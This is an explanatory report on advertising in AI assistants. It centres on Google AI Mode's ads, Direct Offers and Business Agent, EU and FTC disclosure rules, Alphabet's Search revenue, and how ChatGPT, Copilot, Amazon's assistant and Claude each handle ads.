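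In June 2026, OpenAI replaced the "Sponsored" label in ChatGPT with the plainer "Ad", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026).

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires businesses that provide search results to clearly disclose paid ads and payments for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so a list in a chatbot's answer should count as a ranking. The Electronic Commerce Directive requires that people can recognise a commercial message, identify the business behind it and easily find the conditions of any discount.

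The EU's Digital Services Act has a stricter rule for online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which must also tell people the main factors that determined why they are seeing an ad. The act treats search engines as a separate category, so it is doubtful that this rule covers AI Mode. For now the European rules matter mainly for Google's future plans, because no country in its October expansion is in the EU.

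The label "Sponsored deal" beside a named shop's price cut probably makes it clear enough that the shop is promoting something. It's less clear how much of the page the label covers. If AI Mode recommends four rugs and one has "20% off" and "Sponsored deal" beneath it, a shopper could reasonably conclude that the retailer paid to show the discount but that Google chose the rug on its merits.

That would be accurate if AI Mode had picked the rug by relevance alone. If the offer had helped the rug into the list or moved it up, the label would be misleading, because shoppers wouldn't know that payment had affected the recommendation. Both the FTC's approach and the European ban on hidden payments for ranking would then require a label on the whole listing. Google hasn't said whether offers affect which products are listed or how they are ranked, so outsiders can't tell whether the label is adequate.

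In the EU, the retailer would also have to make the offer's conditions, such as an expiry date or a minimum order, easy to find. It is less certain that selection by an AI would count as a condition, since the selected shopper has already qualified and may need to do nothing more.

Retailers do not pay for the ordinary Business Agent, a brand's chat assistant, so a "Sponsored" label would be wrong. Shoppers still need to know that the answers come from a seller's assistant. The European definition of a commercial message covers communication that promotes a company's goods, even indirectly, whether or not the company paid for its position on the page. If the agent carries the shop's name, logo and colours, shoppers can probably tell that it represents the shop. The standard version carries Google's branding instead, so it is more open to challenge under either system.

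Business Agent for Leads is easier to recognize as advertising at first, because the chat opens from an ad labeled "Sponsored". But a student who has asked ten questions about a nursing degree may be reading what looks like ordinary advice, with the label scrolled off the screen. Google could keep the university's name and the word "Ad" fixed at the top of the chat. In the EU, the AI Act would also require Google to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

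Sellers may not welcome such notices. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* cites field research by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which people reacted sharply to learning what kind of sales agent they were talking to. If a clear notice reduces a retailer's sales, competition may push retailers to make notices as inconspicuous as the law allows.

Labels also work only for influence that is visible on the page. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that framing and gradual changes to people's preferences are harder to correct, because people can't discount influence they can't perceive. If a company adjusted its model to suggest buying a pool vacuum cleaner even when chemicals would be enough, it could clearly label every vacuum ad below the answer and still mislead the pool's owner.

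## What the ads earn, and what rival assistants do

Searches in AI Mode earn Google less than ordinary searches. On 28 October 2026, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that strong growth in AI Mode queries had held back Search revenue because of "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", Rijo reported. Alphabet planned to respond by extending ads in AI Mode "to more users and more queries".

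### Search revenue, 2025 to 2026

Alphabet reports revenue from Search together with ads in some of its other services, such as Maps and Gmail. The figure was almost the same in three recent quarters, but growth on the year before was much slower in the last of them:

| Quarter | Search and other revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% |
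| April to June 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| July to September 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

The first row comes from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). In the second row, the growth rate comes from Pichai's remarks in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and the revenue comes from PPC Land. The third row comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

The 12% figure implies revenue of about $56.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If revenue had grown 17% again, it would have reached $66.2 billion, so the slowdown reduced quarterly revenue by about $2.8 billion. How much of that was due to AI Mode is unknown. In *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, Southern (2026) describes AI Mode as one of the reasons Google gave and notes that growth had already slowed the quarter before.

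According to Alphabet's filing, paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price of a click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Paid clicks rose 11% over the first nine months of the year, so their growth must have slowed from roughly 12–13% in the first half.

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but Xinhua's report doesn't include the rate. If it was 15%, for example, paid clicks per search would have fallen by about 6%. That would fit Google's explanation, but AI Overviews could also cause such a fall by answering questions before people reach the ads.

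Other figures from that week are weaker evidence about AI Mode. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, relays a *New York Times* finding that search ads had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. This was mainly because Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion. If cloud revenue had stayed at the previous year's level, Search would have made up about 57% of the total. Alphabet's net income fell 24%, largely because of losses on its shareholdings in other companies, while its operating income rose 30%.

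Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since they began trading in 2004, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). But Alphabet's filing also listed $1.08 trillion of spending commitments, so the fall can't be attributed to AI Mode alone. On 30 October, one user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from Google's search bar, and some news sites described this as a test of removing it. Schwartz couldn't reproduce the change. Google had just introduced ads in AI Mode in ten more countries, which suggests it wasn't retreating from the feature.

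### Why an AI Mode search earns less

Google's income from an average search depends on three things:

revenue per search = share of searches with ads × paid clicks per search with ads × price per click

Suppose ordinary Search shows ads on 20% of searches, one in ten of those searches leads to a paid click, and a click costs $1. Each search earns an average of 2 cents. If AI Mode shows ads on only 6% of searches and the other two figures are the same, each AI Mode search earns 0.6 cents. If a tenth of all searches move to AI Mode, the overall average falls to 1.86 cents, and Google needs about 7.5% more searches to earn the same revenue as before. These figures are invented, but with a gap like this, Google can have record use and disappointing revenue in the same quarter.

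Google's changes on 28 October mostly affect the first part of the formula. They bring ads to users in ten more countries, and to more queries by placing ads under follow-up answers and loosening the rules for exact match keywords. Google had little to lose by starting there, because AI Mode searches without ads earn it no ad revenue.

AI Mode was likely to earn less from ads at first. In February, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that the company was in the "early stages" of experimenting with ways to make money from it, such as ads below the answer. He also said that retail, finance and health had contributed most to Search's growth at the end of 2025. Google excludes finance and healthcare from ads in AI Overviews. If it does the same in AI Mode, ads from two of those three categories will be largely missing there, and shopping ads will have to make up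 the lost revenue.

Lower revenue per search may not mean lower profit if answers also cost less to produce. Alphabet said it cut the cost of running its Gemini models by 78% per unit of work during 2025. Google has not published what an AI Mode answer costs, so outsiders can't work out the margin.

Alphabet also needs the money to fund its investments, which totalled $91.4 billion in 2025 and went mostly to servers, data centres and networks. In February, it planned to invest at least $175 billion in 2026.

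### What a Direct Offer could add

Direct Offers could raise the other two parts of the formula, since a discount may attract more clicks and make each click worth more to the retailer. In the earlier $100 rug example, 100 clicks brought the retailer a margin of $200 without an offer, so it could afford up to $2 a click. If the discount was shown only to people who would not have bought without it, the margin rose to $260 and the limit to $2.60 a click. If everyone saw the discount, the limit fell to $1.60.

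But the retailer's revenue per click rises in both cases. Google's automated bidding can target revenue per dollar of advertising, so it could bid more even when everyone gets the discount. Google would then earn more from a poorly targeted discount until the retailer noticed that its profit was suffering.

Alphabet does not appear to have reported any revenue for Direct Offers or Business Agent. In February, Schindler cited Direct Offers as an example of Google's experiments in AI Mode but gave no revenue figure. Even a successful pilot would be hard to see in Alphabet's accounts, because $100 million a quarter would be less than 0.2% of Search revenue. Google charges no fee for the ordinary Business Agent.

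### Outside measurements of the ads

The two best-known estimates of how often ads appear in AI Mode are Similarweb's figure of nearly 30% of "ad-eligible" queries and Adthena's 5.8% in the United States. They could both be right if Adthena counted all queries and about one in five was eligible for ads. But both companies sell data to marketers, who are more likely to buy it if they think AI Mode matters, and neither figure is much use unless the company publishes its list of queries and explains how it chose them.

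An independent researcher could do better at little cost. Estimating an ad frequency of around 6% to within one percentage point takes about 2,200 randomly chosen queries. The researcher would need to run these in each country, on phones and computers, and record ads under follow-up answers separately from ads under the first answer. Choosing the queries is harder than counting the ads, because a list full of product names would produce far more ads than a sample of what people really ask.

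Click rates and prices are harder to measure from outside. Google says shoppers click sponsored products in AI Mode about as often as unpaid ones, but gives no rate for either. The 4% rise in the price of a click covers all of Search, and Google's reports to advertisers don't show AI Mode separately. To estimate prices in AI Mode, outsiders would need many advertisers to share their account data, and would still have to infer which clicks came from AI Mode.

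Individual advertisers' experience is a poor guide to what the ads earn. Landymore repeats the case of Marshall Evans, a marketer who complained that AI now takes up much of the results page. He cut one client's search advertising from $2,000 a month to $500 and moved the money to streaming services and Reddit. That may well have been right for the client, but Google's paid clicks and average prices both rose in the third quarter, so advertisers as a whole had not cut their spending.

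### The case that ads will bend the advice

Before Google sold ads, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in a 1998 paper describing their search engine that they expected ad-funded search engines to favour advertisers over the people searching. They also reasoned that a better search engine would need fewer ads, because people would find what they wanted without them.

Ad revenue could influence what AI Mode recommends even if Google never sells a recommendation. Suppose Google tests two versions of its answer to the question about the green pool. One explains which chemicals to use. The other gives the same advice but adds that regular vacuuming helps, which makes an ad for a pool vacuum cleaner relevant. If users like both equally and the second earns more, a manager has an obvious reason to choose it. After a thousand such choices, AI Mode could recommend many more purchases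 than it used to.

Companies that supply product information can also influence an answer without paying. In Gabe's screenshots of the golf shoe conversation, the sources beneath AI Mode's answer were entries from Google's product database, and some used the seller's language, such as "Our softest foam combined with premium leather". Shoppers who wanted to check the advice would have found marketing copy and more ads, though Google might have used these sources just because product data is convenient.

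On the February call, Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski said that people increasingly get what they need from the AI's answer rather than from the links. He asked how Google's revenue would keep up with its usefulness, and whether subscriptions would play a larger part. Schindler talked about better matching of ads to long questions and did not address subscriptions. Google already sells subscriptions to its AI products, but Search still depends on advertisers.

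### The reply that bad answers lose users

On one view, Google has more to gain from years of useful answers than from a few extra sales, because it needs people to see its ads. If AI Mode recommended poor rugs because their makers advertised, shoppers would return the rugs and ask ChatGPT next time. Retailers would lose too, because they pay for clicks and earn little from customers who return everything.

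How well this works depends on how many users leave. If a change to the answers raises revenue per search by 10%, Google's total revenue still rises as long as it loses less than about 9% of its searches. It might lose far fewer if people hardly notice the change. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people didn't identify which books a persuasive chatbot was promoting, and people who can't see the bias have no reason to leave because of it. A shopper who buys a decent rug for $100 may never learn that AI Mode could have suggested an equally good one for $70.

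Some evidence from ordinary search suggests that Google can let quality fall without losing revenue. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He cited an internal study from 2020 in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. That weakens the reply considerably, but the study took place before people had AI assistants. A dissatisfied user of AI Mode can now ask another assistant the same question in seconds, so users may be quicker to leave than in 2020.

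Competition between assistants protects users best when they can judge the answers. Someone who asks for a shop's opening hours soon finds out if the answer is wrong, but someone who asks which mattress to buy may take years to find out, and will probably blame the mattress rather than the assistant. Shopping advice is often this hard to judge, and it is also where the ads are most valuable.

### Evidence that would settle the argument

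Google could test whether ads influence the unpaid parts of its answers by answering the same questions for two random groups of users, with its ad system switched off for one. If ads have no influence, the unpaid parts should recommend purchases equally often, suggest products at similar prices, and name advertisers' products at the same rate in both groups. This would detect a model that responds to ads on the page, but not a gradual drift towards commercial answers, because both groups would get the same model.

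Researchers would have to save answers over time to find the drift. Ads reached Australia, Canada and New Zealand on 28 October but had not yet reached the United Kingdom. Anyone who recorded answers to the same shopping questions in all four countries before and after that date could check whether the answers changed more where ads had arrived. Detecting a rise from 40% to 43% in the share of answers that recommend a purchase would take about 4,200 questions in each group. Finding no difference would not rule out influence, because Google may use one model everywhere and tune it for its largest market.

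Google's internal rules would be more informative than either test. The critics' concern is realistic if the teams that approve changes to AI Mode's answers can see how each change affects ad revenue, and much less so if they see only measures of accuracy and user satisfaction. Google could let an outside auditor confirm what the teams see without publishing the measures.

### What other companies have chosen

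OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began in the United States in February. The ads appear below the answer for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI chooses them based on the conversation's topic and, if the user's settings allow, past chats and past responses to ads. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations and that it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day, a choice Google doesn't offer in AI Mode.

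OpenAI's promise about answers is broader than anything Google has said about Direct Offers, because Google has not ruled out that an offer helps a product get onto the list. But it is still only a promise, and checking it would require the same tests. OpenAI argues that ads let more people use ChatGPT without paying, and says it does not try to maximise the time they spend on it.

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026 and promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no product placements that users had not asked for. It argued that if a user mentions trouble sleeping, for example, an assistant without ads can simply look for the cause, while one with ads has a reason to look for a sale. It also objected to ads kept separate from the answer, arguing that they reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer.

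Keeping its assistant ad-free is also good marketing for Anthropic, and it costs Anthropic less than it would cost Google because Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers. Anthropic has said it might change the policy and promised to explain its reasons if it does. An ad-free assistant can still be shaped by commercial incentives. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to make the free version less useful, but this doesn't give it a reason to recommend one product over another.

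Microsoft has shown ads in its assistant, now called Copilot, since 2023. The ads come from advertisers' ordinary Microsoft campaigns and appear below the answer. Copilot can introduce an ad with a sentence linking it to the conversation, a feature Microsoft calls "ad voice". AI Mode's heading above the golf shoe ads worked much the same way.

Amazon goes further. Brands and sellers can advertise in the shopping assistant it launched as Rufus in 2024, and the assistant may write text to go with the ad. In November 2025, Amazon introduced sponsored prompts, which are suggested questions about an advertiser's product. When a shopper taps one, the assistant answers it, so the advertiser has in effect paid to choose the subject of the conversation. Shoppers at least know that Amazon is a store, but the company may earn money from both the ad and the sale.

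The table gives the companies' own descriptions. Those for ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app date from early 2026, except for ChatGPT's label, which OpenAI changed in June.

| Assistant | Who may pay | Where the ad sits | What selects it | Label | Can payment affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | Businesses with eligible Google Ads campaigns | Below or inside the answer, including follow-ups | The search or conversation, plus an auction | "Sponsored" or "Sponsored deal" | Google describes separate systems, but hasn't said whether offers affect which products appear |
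| ChatGPT | Advertisers OpenAI accepts | Below the answer | Topic; past chats and ad responses if settings allow | "Ad" since June | No, according to OpenAI |
| Copilot | Microsoft advertisers | Below the answer | The conversation | Marked as advertising | The ad follows the answer, but Copilot may introduce it |
| Amazon's assistant | Brands and sellers on Amazon | In the chat and as suggested questions | The conversation and the product being viewed | "Sponsored" | Yes, in that a sponsored prompt sets the subject |
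| Claude | Nobody | No ads | Not applicable | Not applicable | No, according to Anthropic |
| Gemini app | Nobody, as of February | No ads | Not applicable | Not applicable | No ads to affect it |

Google has not promised to keep the Gemini app free of ads. Asked about it in February, Schindler said the company was concentrating on the free version and subscriptions, but that ads had "always been part of scaling products to reach billions of people". He added that Google was "not rushing anything". The app had 750 million monthly users then and reached a billion users by October, so Google is now giving up more income by not showing ads there.

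As long as the app has no ads, researchers can also examine AI Mode by comparing the two. Both use Gemini models and the same product database, so a researcher could ask each which rug suits a busy dining room and compare the prices and brands they recommend. A difference would not prove that ads were the cause, because Google designs the two products for different purposes. But if AI Mode consistently recommended more expensive products, or more products from sellers who advertise, Google would need to explain why.
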